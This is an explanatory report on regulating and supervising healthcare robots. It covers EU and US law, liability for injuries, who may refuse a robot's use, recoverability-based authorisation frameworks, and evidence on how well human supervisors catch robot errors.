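The 2026 amendments took robots that count as machinery, such as many delivery robots, out of the main part of the AI Act. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028, including rules on human oversight for manufacturers. The AI Act will not require a hospital that uses such a robot to assign an overseer, unless the robot is high-risk for another reason.

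A hospital can also change a robot's legal category by giving it a medical purpose. If it programs a general-purpose robot such as Pepper to treat stroke patients, for example, it may take on some of a manufacturer's duties. The Medical Device Regulation has lighter rules for devices that a health institution makes and uses itself, but they still require documentation and a justification. Staff who think of this as installing an app may not realise that these rules apply.

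### Safety standards

Manufacturers usually follow technical standards to show that a robot is physically safe. The standards are voluntary, but regulators accept compliance as evidence of safety, so few manufacturers ignore them.

| Standard | Robots covered |
|---|---|
| IEC 80601-2-78 (2019) | Medical robots for rehabilitation, assessment, compensation or alleviation |
| IEC 80601-2-77 (2019) | Robotically assisted surgical equipment |
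| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots: mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers |
| BS 8611 (2016, revised 2023) | Any robot, for ethical hazards such as deception and overreliance |

ISO 13482 excludes medical devices, so an exoskeleton's purpose again decides which rules it must meet. A frame that helps a healthy older person climb a hill is a physical assistant under that standard. If the manufacturer sells a similar frame to retrain walking after a stroke, the medical standard applies, even though the two users' knees may be equally fragile.

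The first three standards deal mainly with hazards such as excessive force, unexpected movement, instability and failure to stop. An engineer can test for these with sensors and a dummy leg. A robot seal that frightens a resident could pass all of these tests. BS 8611, a British guide, does address psychological and social harm. It helps designers think about these hazards but has no pass mark. None of the four specifies which profession should supervise the robot in a hospital.

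### State laws on AI in therapy

Some American states have gone much further than device law, though only for mental health care. Illinois passed the strictest of the early laws in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative and some supporting work, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

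The Illinois law does not mention robots, but its definition of AI is broad enough to include software inside one. It therefore prohibits a humanoid robot from counseling a depressed patient, just as it prohibits a chatbot from doing so. The licensed professional the law requires can be a psychologist or a clinical social worker and need not be a physician.

A therapist's supervision might not make the robot legal either. In the DREAM project, a therapist could veto each of NAO's actions before the robot carried it out. If an Illinois court regarded this kind of autism therapy as behavioural health care, the veto might not be enough, because the robot still speaks to the child and its software reads the child's face. A robot with a hidden human operator might be legal, since a person chooses its words. That would be odd, because hiding the operator misleads patients.

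Nevada also passed a law in 2025, which bars companies from offering AI that is programmed to do what would count as mental or behavioural health care if a person did it, or claiming that their AI can provide such care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to make clear that they are not human, and it limits suppliers' advertising and sale of users' data. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal talk. The California law defines these chatbots by their human-like conversation and ability to meet a user's social needs, so it could well cover a talking companion robot.

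These laws do not cover most healthcare robots, because physiotherapy, lifting and surgery are not mental health care, and robot seals do not provide counselling. The Illinois law does not cover a robot that only leads arm exercises after a stroke, but it may apply if the developer adds a feature that counsels patients about their depression. Hospitals should check for such features after software updates, because an update can add one without changing how the robot looks.

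### Who is liable for one injury?

Suppose a stroke patient trains on a gait robot in a hospital. The robot's manual lists severe spasticity as a contraindication. A physician examined the patient two months ago and ordered the sessions, but the spasticity has since become much worse. During the third session, a thigh muscle tightens, the robot keeps bending the knee, and a ligament tears. The therapist sees the leg jerk but takes six seconds to press the stop button. A recent software update has also made the robot slower to detect resistance.

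The software update is the patient's best argument against the manufacturer. Under European product liability law, she must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. A new directive makes this easier for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, covers defects from updates under the manufacturer's control, and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A robot that the hospital bought last year stays under the 1985 rules, which have none of these provisions.

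In Europe, the therapist's slowness would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, though the manufacturer could try to recover part of it from the hospital. In 2017, members of the European Parliament suggested instead that liability depend on how autonomous the robot was and how much instruction it had received. A trainer's responsibility would increase with the length of the training. The EU has not adopted this approach or the compulsory robot insurance that the Parliament asked the Commission to consider.

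In the United States, whether a patient can sue a robot's manufacturer depends partly on how the robot reached the market. In 1996, the Supreme Court allowed many state-law claims about the safety of devices that the FDA had cleared, but in 2008 it ruled that full FDA approval blocks most such claims. A gait robot would normally be a cleared device, so the patient could sue. The manufacturer would reply that it had warned about spasticity. In most states, it can meet its duty to warn by informing the physician, who is supposed to tell the patient what matters.

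A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees. It can also be at fault itself, for instance if it installed the update without testing it or put an untrained therapist in charge.

These duties overlapped in a case about the da Vinci surgical robot. In 2008, a surgeon in Washington State who was new to the robot used it to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. The manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, had advised against starting with patients who were obese or had previously had abdominal surgery, and Taylor was obese. He suffered serious complications. A jury cleared the manufacturer, but in 2017 the state's supreme court ordered a new trial because the jurors had not been told that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. The court reasoned that the hospital needed the warnings too because it had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. A hospital that receives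 such warnings will find it harder to argue that choosing patients was entirely the surgeon's responsibility.

The physician did not break device law by ordering the robot. The patient would have to show that a competent physician would have examined her again before the sessions began, or arranged for someone else to do so. The manufacturer's list would be strong evidence because it specified exactly what to look for. The physician might reply that spasticity changes from week to week and that the therapist was better placed to notice. That is a reasonable point if someone had asked the therapist to check, but not if the physician and therapist each assumed the other would.

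A therapist who fails to stop a robot can be negligent, but the law compares them with a reasonably competent colleague. A six-second delay may be too long for someone standing beside the patient with a hand near the stop button, though it may be understandable if the robot often jerks harmlessly.

The patient would also have to prove that a faster reaction would have saved the ligament. If it tore in the first half-second, no human supervisor could have prevented the injury, so the therapist's delay did not cause it. If the robot pulled on the damaged knee for another five seconds and made the tear worse, the therapist may be liable for the additional harm. The robot's log of forces and times could show which happened, so the hospital should preserve it before anyone resets the machine.

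Her position also depends on what the hospital asked of her. If she had told her manager that she could not watch three gait robots at once, and the manager had told her to carry on, the hospital would bear much of the blame for those six seconds.

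## Who should decide that a robot is unsuitable, and how?

A therapist watching three gait robots can stop any of them, but she usually cannot decide that the hospital should run only one. Someone else makes that decision, and a third person may decide whether a given patient uses a robot at all. At least four parties can refuse the use of a robot, and each knows something the others do not.

| Who | What they can refuse | What they know best |
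|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Use of the robot for a task, for every patient | Incidents on other wards, maintenance, software changes, staffing at night |
| The clinician who assesses the patient | Use with this patient | Diagnosis, scans, medicines and the likely course of the illness |
| The patient, or a legal proxy | Use on the patient's own body | Pain, fear and what would make the risk worthwhile; a proxy may know what the patient used to want |
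| The staff member at the session | The session, from that moment | How the patient is today and what the robot is doing now |

A hospital has to approve each of a robot's tasks separately, so it needs a record of what it has allowed. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose that hospitals keep an "automation scope of practice" for clinical software, which lists what a system may do and under which conditions. If those conditions were not met, the hospital would withhold, downgrade or suspend the permission. For example, a hospital might allow a lifting robot to transfer patients from bed to chair with two trained staff, and suspend that permission on any shift that has only one.

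Some systems may have no such arrangements. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review of monitoring and assistive systems, found no identifiable governance for two of the eight in which the system itself governed the action. The sample is small, and someone may have been in charge without this being documented. But undocumented governance doesn't help a nurse who needs to know who can reverse the robot's action.

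Even good authorisation doesn't settle whether a robot is suitable for a particular patient. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* observes that the EU's AI Act covers whether a system is safe to operate, and makes this mainly the responsibility of the companies that provide it and the organisations that deploy it. For example, a gait trainer can be safe to operate but still unsuitable for a woman whose hip would break in it.

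The staff member at the session has the least formal power and the least time. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real ones, who spends a week failing to find anyone able to override the hospital's AI scheduling system. A patient hanging in a lifting robot cannot wait for such a search, so whoever is beside the robot must be able to stop it without finding a manager.

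A robot should be used only if all four parties agree. This risks turning away patients who would have benefited, but hospitals can reduce that risk by limiting each refusal to what the person refusing knows enough to decide. For example, a care worker who sees that a patient is frightened knows enough to end that day's session, but not to bar the patient from using the robot permanently. Staff should also give a reason for refusing and a date for review, though patients need not give a reason.

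### When the deciders disagree

Suppose a man with a spinal cord injury wants to walk in an exoskeleton, but his physician fears that his thigh bone will break. He might reply that the risk is his to take, as it would be if he went skiing, and he would be partly right, because how much walking is worth to him is not a medical question. But he needs other people to help carry out the treatment, and his consent permits them to help without obliging them to. Liu and Liu (2026) make the general point in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* that a patient's willingness does not establish that something is safe, and that a clinician's approval does not replace the patient's permission.

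How a physician and patient should resolve a disagreement depends largely on what they disagree about. If the physician thinks a fracture is likely and the patient doesn't, a scan and a second opinion from someone who knows the device may settle it. If they agree on the risk but disagree about whether walking is worth it, the physician should give the patient's view great weight and look for something both can accept, such as shorter sessions in a harness. The physician may still refuse if the likely harm is severe and permanent, in which case the patient may ask another clinic.

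*Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* makes a similar distinction for cases where patients and clinicians disagree over AI health advice. Low-risk matters are settled through shared decision-making, while safety-critical conflicts may need a second review, or the involvement of a specialist or the institution. With a robot seal, a clinician would rarely have grounds to overrule a willing patient.

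If the clinician is willing to use a robot but a patient who understands the choice refuses, the robot should not be used. Staff should still ask why. A patient who refuses a gait trainer may be afraid of falling, which a demonstration could ease, or may dislike having students watch, which is easier to fix. Liu and Liu, in their paper on AI agents, add two conditions that also suit robots. Patients should be able to withdraw permission without relying solely on the machine they object to, and a clinic should not treat the lack of an immediate replacement as continued consent. The clinic should tell the patient what they would get instead, even if that is half as many sessions.

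Refusing a robot is also different from refusing the care it delivers. A patient who won't let a machine turn her in bed still needs turning to prevent pressure sores, so staff should offer to do it by hand. If she cannot understand the decision, a legal proxy may agree to the robot for her, but she may still be frightened of it. Pushing a companion robot away should be enough to end the session, since forcing it on her would not comfort her. If she resists a treatment she needs, the proxy and the clinician have to weigh her distress against the harm of going without, and try the least upsetting method first.

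Families and bedside staff often disagree because they see the patient at different hours. A son who visits on Sunday afternoons might see his father laughing with a robot dog, while the care worker sees him searching the corridor for it that night. Both may be right. The care worker should be able to put the dog away that night without the son's agreement. Before anyone withdraws it permanently, the clinician responsible for the father's use of the robot could ask both to note, for two weeks, how he is before, during and an hour after each session.

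Notes will not settle a disagreement about dignity. A daughter may find it humiliating that her mother, a retired judge, cradles a toy seal, even though staff can see that it calms her. If the daughter is the legal proxy, her job is to represent what her mother would want, which is hard to separate from her own embarrassment. Her mother's pleasure should also count heavily, because the decision affects her most directly. Staff should listen to a relative who is not the proxy, but that relative should not have a veto. If they cannot agree, a hospital ethics committee can help.

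### The doctor on the screen

The best-known dispute over whether a robot suited a patient concerns Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old with chronic lung disease who arrived unable to breathe at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California, in March 2019. It is unclear whether anyone asked him about the robot. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Robot tells California man he’s dying; hospital defends telemedicine*, a nurse told his granddaughter, Annalisia Wilharm, that a doctor would be making his rounds. A telepresence robot rolled in, and the doctor on its screen said there was "no lung left". Quintana was hard of hearing in his right ear and the robot could not get to the other side of the bed, so Wilharm had to repeat the news to him. He died two days after arriving.

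A physician mediated this encounter. He chose the words and could answer questions, and the robot made no medical decision. The family still objected to the robot. The patient's daughter said that such news should be "done by a human being and not a machine", though she had no complaint about using one for "normal news".

Kaiser Permanente said it regretted falling short of the patient's expectations, but pointed out that physicians had visited him earlier and that the video visit did not deliver the first diagnosis. Its policy was to have a nurse or doctor in the room. Krasniansky's *Navigating Sensitive Hospital Conversations in the Age of Telemedicine* reports an allegation that Quintana did not get this support, whereas MPR News' *In telling man he would soon die, technology overwhelms humanity* (2019), citing CNN, describes a nurse who was present but silent. Both could be true, since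 a nurse can be in the room, as the policy required, without giving any support. A better rule would have given the nurse specific tasks, such as checking that Quintana could hear and asking whether he wanted to have this conversation by video.

Commentators disagreed about who should have judged whether the robot was suitable. Joel Zivot, an intensive-care physician, defended conversations held through a robot and blamed doctors' poor training in giving bad news. Selinger and Caplan (2019), in *The Problem With Doctors Communicating via Robot is Attitudes About Technology*, replied that some people would feel disrespected by even the kindest doctor on a screen, so only patients can judge whether a robot is suitable for them. They wanted hospitals to seek consent on admission, using a form that mentions grim prognoses and lists the alternatives to a robot.

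Others thought the hospital had used a reasonable tool badly. *Should a Robot Tell You You're Going to Die?* suggests that headphones or captions would have solved the hearing problem, and argues that one grieving family should not decide for all the families who would otherwise wait hours to see a doctor. This is a good reason not to ban such robots, but hospitals could still ask each patient before using one.

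Satisfaction studies cannot replace asking the patient, because patients differ and a device that suits a routine consultation can be wrong for delivering a prognosis. *The Disclosure of Bad News Over the Phone vs. in Person*, a review of 11 studies, found no link between telephone disclosure and greater distress, but the studies of distress covered new cancer diagnoses and genetic risks, not imminent death. HealthExec reported that, of 40 emergency patients who saw a doctor on a tablet mounted on a dog-like robot, 93% were satisfied. Yet *The Use of Patient-Facing Teleconsultations in the National Health Service* cites acute patients who held opposing views on receiving bad news by video.

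An admission form is weak evidence of what a patient wants, because a patient who cannot breathe will sign almost anything. Krasniansky also notes that patients in an emergency room may consent under considerable duress. Toomey, in *How to Think About Prognosis by Telemedicine*, calls consent a stop-gap and asks what hospitals should do when a patient has expressed no preference. One reason he gives for doubting that video can match a visit is that a doctor on a screen cannot touch the patient.

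The nurse could ask just before the call, when the patient or a relative knows roughly what is coming. If nobody can answer, it seems right to give news of dying in person unless waiting would deprive the patient of something important. Klugman, in *Delivering Bad News Via Robot*, accepts video if an in-person visit would come much later, and a night is a long delay for someone with two days left.

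### How recoverable is the failure?

The Fremont robot could upset a patient but was unlikely to injure him. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* on 26 November 2026, Liu and Liu (2026) propose how much a hospital should let robots do when they push, lift and cut. They argue that AI needs different governance once it acts physically, because its errors can then cause immediate and lasting bodily harm.

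They call their rule "recoverability-gated entrustment". A robot must first show that it is competent, which is also roughly what the American Medical Association asks of clinical AI in a framework described by Bruce (2026), in *AMA*. Competence is not enough for Liu and Liu, however. How much authority the robot gets also depends on whether people could recover from its credible failures. Recoverability has four parts, which a robot that turns patients in bed can illustrate:

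- **Detectability** is whether anyone would notice the failure in time. A patient with dementia may not say that her arm is trapped.
- **Interruptibility** is whether someone, or an automatic cut-off, could stop the action before it does harm. Stopping halfway must not leave her on the edge of the mattress.
- **Reversibility or clinical compensability** is whether staff could undo the result or make up for it with treatment. They can roll her back from an awkward position, but surgery only partly makes up for a broken hip.
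- **Consequence boundedness** is whether something limits the worst outcome, such as a cap on the robot's force.

A hospital would apply these tests to a "physical entrustment ladder", which gives a robot increasing physical authority. Liu and Liu's paper on clinical software sets out five levels of authority, from A0 to A4, that help to show how this could work. The right-hand column applies those five levels to the bed-turning robot.

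| Level for software | What it might mean for a bed-turning robot |
|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Shows how long ago staff last turned the patient |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends a turn, which staff perform by hand |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares the turn and waits for a nurse's approval |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Turns the patient on schedule, within set limits of angle and force |
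| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Changes the schedule and angles as the patient's condition changes |

When software moves from A2 to A3, a person no longer approves each case. The step from A1 to A2 matters at least as much for a robot, because the machine starts touching the patient and can carry out an approved turn badly. Liu and Liu say that greater autonomy is optional, so a hospital could keep the robot at A2 permanently.

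The proposal's checklist, PACER-AI, tells a hospital what to examine before it lets a robot act. The questions are examples for the same robot.

| Letter | What it covers | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| P | Perception reliability | Can the robot detect an arm under a blanket? |
| A | Action scope and actuation envelope | How far, how fast and how hard may it push? |
| C | Clinical context and control locus | Which patients is it for, and who can control it from where? |
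| E | Evidence through action-grounded validation | Has anyone tested the whole turn, from sensing to movement? |
| R | Recoverability, responsibility and forensic sufficiency | Can staff rescue the patient, who answers for it, and would the log show what happened? |

Liu and Liu want human control to sit where it can change the outcome, which is why the "control locus" matters. A nurse watching a camera from the ward desk cannot free a trapped arm, and even a nurse at the bedside cannot react to everything. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) assigns fast hazards, such as collisions and loss of balance, to automatic protection, and leaves decisions that allow time for judgement to people.

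Liu and Liu illustrate the method with a robot that repositions a patient. If the robot fails the recovery criteria, the hospital must restrict it, have it redesigned or refuse to authorise it. If the robot cannot reliably detect a trapped arm, for example, the hospital might restrict it to turning patients with the blanket off and a nurse at the bedside, provided the nurse could stop it in time. If she couldn't, the manufacturer might add pressure sensors, and the hospital would test the robot again. The hospital should refuse to authorise the robot for a patient whose arm would break before the nurse or the sensors could react.

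### Authority that shrinks with the margin for recovery

A change in the patient or the ward can make a robot's permission unsafe even if the robot stays the same. Liu and Liu's related proposal of 19 November, which concerns AI agents that manage care over weeks, therefore ties an agent's authority to the patient's "recovery margin", the remaining opportunity to correct a mistake. The margin has at least three components, and plenty of one cannot make up for a dangerous shortage of another. Biological reserve is whether the body can still benefit from correction. Operational reserve is whether people can review the situation and reach the patient in time. Epistemic reserve is whether they still have enough reliable information to know what to do.

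In their example, an AI agent looks after a traveller who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and requires regular blood tests. The agent briefly postpones a test, continues the approved dose, tells the patient that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each step may be defensible, but if closing the task deletes the only reminder, the patient's blood could become dangerously thin without anyone noticing.

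Liu and Liu propose that a separate system watch for this and automatically narrow the agent's permissions while there is still time to act. The agent could still contact the patient and make recommendations, but could not postpone the test again or change the dose. To take over, a clinician must reconstruct what has happened and accept responsibility, not just acknowledge an alert. Even after a better reading, the agent regains its authority only when a person decides what it may do and for how long.

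A robot that loses its authority must still leave the patient in a safe position, and the patient still needs care. If the bed-turning robot may act by itself during the day but only recommend turns at night, when one nurse covers the ward, that nurse has to find a colleague to help turn the patient.

Liu and Liu describe both proposals as conceptual and say they need empirical validation, so nobody knows whether hospitals that adopted them would injure fewer patients. The paper on agents also describes some likely practical problems, including needless alarms and clinicians who get used to clicking "approve".

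The strongest objection to criteria such as interruptibility is that they focus on what happens when a robot fails, while a patient also needs to know how often it fails and what would happen without it. Laser eye surgery does badly on interruptibility because it can finish in seconds, but a surgeon's hand would not necessarily be safer. A tired nurse who turns heavy patients alone at night may hurt more of them than a robot would. *From emergence to recoverability* argues that recovery from health software failures depends less on the software's quality than on the organisation's ability to notice trouble and respond, including through backup systems and flexible staffing. If the same holds for robots, strict criteria would exclude them first from the hospitals with the fewest staff, where patients may then go unturned.

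Liu and Liu partly accept this. Their paper on agents says that restrictions can also cause harm and deepen inequality, and that when no clinician is available in time, hospitals should compare agents with the realistic alternatives. But if a bad alternative can justify using an agent that fails the recoverability test, recoverability becomes one consideration among several rather than a strict requirement.

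A hospital still has good reason to be strict with a new robot, because nobody knows its failure rate yet. A robot that injures a patient once in every hundred turns, on average, has about a 5% chance of completing 300 turns without an injury. Requiring that the robot's errors be recoverable protects patients if the hospital has overestimated it. As the robot's record grows, the hospital can give more weight to how it compares with staff doing the same task.

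### An invented example: one patient, three robots

Mrs Halloran, an invented patient, is 82 and has moderate dementia and severe osteoporosis. A stroke four weeks ago weakened her left leg. Her daughter is her legal proxy. On Monday 1 March, staff on her rehabilitation ward consider three robots that the hospital has authorised for the ward: a robot seal, a motorised gait trainer and a bed-turning robot. The limits and dates are illustrations, not clinical advice.

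| | Companion robot | Gait trainer | Repositioning robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Nurse asks about animals and past frights | Physician reads the bone scan; physiotherapist tests strength and whether she can report pain | Physiotherapist checks joints; nurse checks skin and her reaction to handling |
| Decider | Daughter agrees to the plan; Mrs Halloran decides each time | Physician and physiotherapist; either can refuse | Charge nurse and physiotherapist, with the physician's advice and the daughter's consent |
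| Decision | Try it | Refuse | Restrict: a nurse at the bedside approves each turn |
| Trial session | 15 minutes in the afternoon, seal on the table, nurse beside her | None, because the first step could break a bone | One slow partial turn by day, with two staff |
| Stop rules | She pushes it away, cries, says no or starts to worry about it | For walking by hand instead: pain, dizziness or a buckling knee | A cry, a trapped limb, a hand gripping the rail or force above the limit |
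| Record | Mood before, during and an hour after | Reason, date of the scan and what she gets instead | Who approved it, angle, force, her reaction and her skin |
| Review date | 15 March | 1 June, or sooner if the ward gets a different device | 2 March, then every Monday |

The seal needs the lightest assessment because a nurse can take it away within a minute. If Mrs Halloran pushes it away on the first afternoon, the nurse offers it only once more, on another day. If she takes it home, the hospital's authorisation no longer covers it, and her daughter takes over watching for distress. Fiske and colleagues called for provisions on AI used outside professional supervision. Until these exist, the ward could at least give the daughter the same stop rules in writing.

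Mrs Halloran's daughter and physician disagree about the gait trainer. Mrs Halloran nods when anyone asks whether she wants to walk, and her daughter thinks the risk is worth taking. The physician points to the manufacturer's exclusion of severe osteoporosis, and a physiotherapist from another clinic agrees. *A Multimodal Therapist-Supervised Robotic Gait-Training Platform with Phase-Synchronized Infrared Thermal Biofeedback*, a concept paper on a similar machine, warns that risks can also arise from the fitting sequence and from incorrect recovery after a fault, and Mrs Halloran may not be able to explain that a strap hurts. The refusal has a drawback, because the early months after a stroke are valuable for relearning to walk. Two therapists therefore practise standing and stepping with her by hand three times a week.

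The bed-turning robot does poorly on detectability because the patient may not report a trapped arm, but a nurse who can see both arms can largely make up for that during a slow turn. If the robot stops and the patient shows signs of new pain, staff leave it off until a physician has examined her. On nights with one nurse on the ward, the robot only gives reminders, and the nurse calls a colleague to help turn her by hand.

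If the nurse stops a turn at 2.40 and hands over to a colleague, the log should include the time and the details that *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording: who or what was in control, what information supported the change and whether the next person actually took over. Each review date also needs a named person responsible for it. Liu and Liu suggest a ledger for AI agents in which every outstanding duty has a deadline and a named person, and passes to someone else only when the new person accepts it. If nobody reviews the seal or the bed-turning robot in time, the permission can lapse and staff can go back to working without the robot. An overdue review of the gait trainer would leave the refusal in place, and Mrs Halloran is unlikely to complain, so the physiotherapist is named as responsible for the 1 June review.

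## Does human supervision catch a robot's mistakes?

A rule that puts a nurse beside a bed-turning robot protects the patient only if she stops the robot before it hurts them. To do so, she has to notice that something is wrong, understand what the robot is doing, decide to overrule it, and act in time. If she fails at any step, the patient is no safer than if she were absent. A nurse who managed each step nine times out of ten would stop about 66% of the robot's mistakes (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66) and fail to stop the other third.

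Real figures for healthcare robots are scarce. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* that researchers have put much more effort into what surgical robots can do than into how surgeons can check them. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (2022) reported that studies of automated surgical tasks rarely assessed the handover to the surgeon. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) lists experiments in which autonomous assistants shortened tasks, reduced the surgeon's workload or raised the surgeon's confidence, but a confident surgeon won't necessarily spot the assistant's mistakes.

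Much of the evidence about supervision therefore comes from clinical software, driving simulators and factory robots, and it carries over only in part.

### Noticing that something is wrong

People are bad at watching a machine that almost always works. Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, cite studies in which people monitored automation poorly during long inactive periods and usually trusted it too much. A therapist who has watched a gait robot take 2,000 good steps may well be looking elsewhere when it takes a bad one.

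Seeing a robot fail may not keep its supervisor alert for long. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had people use a self-driving system in a simulator. When the automation failed, drivers trusted it less and watched it more. Their extra monitoring stopped as soon as the failure ended, and their trust later recovered completely. They also watched more closely when the drive was risky, which is sensible, but a robot can fail in an easy session too. If therapists behave like these drivers, a ward can't rely on a past failure to keep them alert.

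Having to decide when to step in also tires the supervisor. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that she has to monitor the robot continuously and predict accurately what it will do next.

Sometimes the person who notices a problem isn't the one at the controls. A nurse at the operating table, for example, may see something the surgeon at the console cannot. Simonson, Corpin and Steele (2025), in *Miscommunication associated with flow disruptions in the robotic operating room*, say that miscommunication occurs up to three times an hour in robotic operating rooms, and they observed 75 operations to study the disruption it causes. A nurse with a stop button could halt the robot without first having to explain the problem to the surgeon.

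### Understanding what the robot is doing

A supervisor can see what a robot is doing and still misread it. Marano and colleagues describe awareness of a situation as perceiving the relevant cues, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. Suppose an exercise robot falls silent. It may be waiting for the patient to answer, or its camera may have lost track of her arm. The two look identical from across the room, but telling the robot to carry on would be risky only in the second case.

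Some errors are hard to see even when someone looks straight at them. Before a robot drills into bone, software may align an X-ray taken during the operation with an earlier three-dimensional scan. A bad alignment is called a registration error, and the same kind of error occurs in bone milling. Cho and colleagues report in their review that people checking these alignments by eye can tell large errors from small ones better than chance, but not reliably enough to depend on.

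Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) tested whether a second AI program would help people judge alignments in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*. Five people with engineering backgrounds viewed images of the pelvis and accepted or rejected each alignment, with 12 judgements in each condition. An error of 2 mm or more counted as a bad alignment. The researchers weighted the results to reflect how often the AI was right across its whole test set.

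| Who judged the alignment | Correct |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% |
| Person who saw the AI's verdict | 71% |
| Person who saw the verdict and an explanation | 68% |
| AI alone | 76% |

People performed much better with the AI's help, but they did not improve on the AI's own performance. They often accepted its wrong answers, and the explanations raised their trust more than their accuracy. The AI's most common mistake, accepting a bad alignment, was also the dangerous one. It happened in about 19% of cases, while the AI rejected a good alignment in about 5%.

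Sixty judgements per condition are too few to draw much from the gap between 71% and 76%. The participants were also not surgeons, and a surgeon who knows the patient's anatomy might do better. Still, the result casts doubt on any rule based on the assumption that adding a human check always helps.

### Deciding to overrule it

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* describes two forms of automation bias. People may follow a recommendation despite evidence against it, or fail to act because the system gave no alert. The engineers in the alignment test showed the first form. The second is a particular danger with robots that call a therapist when help is needed, because the therapist may assume that no call means the patient is fine.

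For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany about software that would organise and carry out work by itself. One nurse feared that people would "stop questioning the system because it usually works".

Deferring to a machine isn't always a mistake. In the alignment test, the AI was right more often than the people, so a participant who overruled it at random would have done worse. A supervisor's value depends on overruling the AI in the right cases.

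Findings about software carry over to robots imperfectly. A robot's mistakes may be easier to notice, because its supervisor can see cues that software doesn't give, such as a jerking leg or a wincing patient. But a robot that acts by itself keeps moving while a therapist hesitates, whereas advisory software does nothing to the patient if a doctor ignores it. Hesitating therefore has the same effect as approving the movement, which probably makes automation bias more dangerous with a robot than with advisory software.

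### Acting in time

After deciding to intervene, the supervisor still needs time to take control. Published times vary widely, partly because researchers start and stop timing at different points.

| Setting | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car, no immediate hazard | Taking back control | 1.9–25.7 s |
| Factory robot that tightens bolts | From stopping the robot to controlling it by hand | 3–10 s |
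| Nursing robot, helper on site | Resolving the failure | 10–50 s |
| Nursing robot, remote helper | Resolving the failure | 40–90 s |

Levendovics and colleagues cite the driving figures. In an emergency people may try to react faster, but the extra mental load can slow them down. In the researchers' own experiment, 15 drivers sat at the console of a da Vinci surgical robot, which served as a driving simulator, and typed a text message until an alarm sounded. In the real emergencies, the car would reach a pedestrian three seconds after the alarm. Half the scenarios were false alarms and drivers were penalized for braking needlessly, so they had to look before they acted. A therapist who hears a robot's alarm is in much the same position.

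The factory figures come from 20 trials in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025). They exclude the time needed to notice the fault, because timing started when the operator stopped the robot. The nursing robot's times are ranges that Genua, Boguslavskii and Li took from one of their earlier studies and used in a simulation in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026).

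Half a minute is fast enough to respond when a nursing robot has dropped a box of tablets, but too slow when a motor is forcing a stiff knee to bend. Pressing a stop button is faster than taking over, but the supervisor must still notice the problem, understand it and decide to act. Even the most attentive supervisor cannot do this in time for the fastest hazards.

### One therapist, four robots

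Supervision saves the most staff time when one person looks after several robots. Suppose four robots each call the therapist three times an hour, and each call takes her two minutes. The 12 calls take up 24 minutes, so she is busy 40% of the time. If the calls come at random, about four in ten will arrive while she is dealing with another and have to wait.

| Robots | Therapist busy | Calls that must wait | Average wait for those calls |
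|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 2 in 10 | 1 min 15 s |
| 4 | 40% | 4 in 10 | 1 min 40 s |
| 6 | 60% | 6 in 10 | 2 min 30 s |
| 8 | 80% | 8 in 10 | 5 min |

Doubling the robots from four to eight triples the wait. The table uses the standard formula for a simple queue, which assumes an endless supply of callers. A robot that is already waiting can't call again, so with four robots the true share is closer to three in ten. Other simplifications make the table too optimistic. If calls vary widely in length around the same two-minute average, the typical wait with four robots can double to more than three minutes. Patients who all start at nine will also tend to tire at about the same time.

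Waiting for the therapist is harmless if the robot has stopped by itself and the patient is safe and comfortable. Someone who is practising arm movements at a table and needs an easier game loses a couple of minutes. The wait is dangerous if the robot is still moving, if stopping has left the patient standing in an exoskeleton or hanging from a lift, or if the patient is ill. A patient with chest pain needs help sooner than one with a frozen touchscreen, so the alarm has to show the therapist whether the call is urgent. The post-stroke robot tested in Pavia, for instance, alerts the therapist and waits both when it has misunderstood three replies and when a patient feels unwell.

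The calculation also leaves out any problem that doesn't trigger a call. While the therapist helps one patient, nobody is watching the other three. Each patient can expect her to be busy with somebody else about 30% of the time.

If two therapists supervise eight robots together, fewer than a quarter of calls have to wait, compared with four in ten if each supervises four robots alone. But sharing requires each therapist to know eight patients well enough to recognise when something is wrong.

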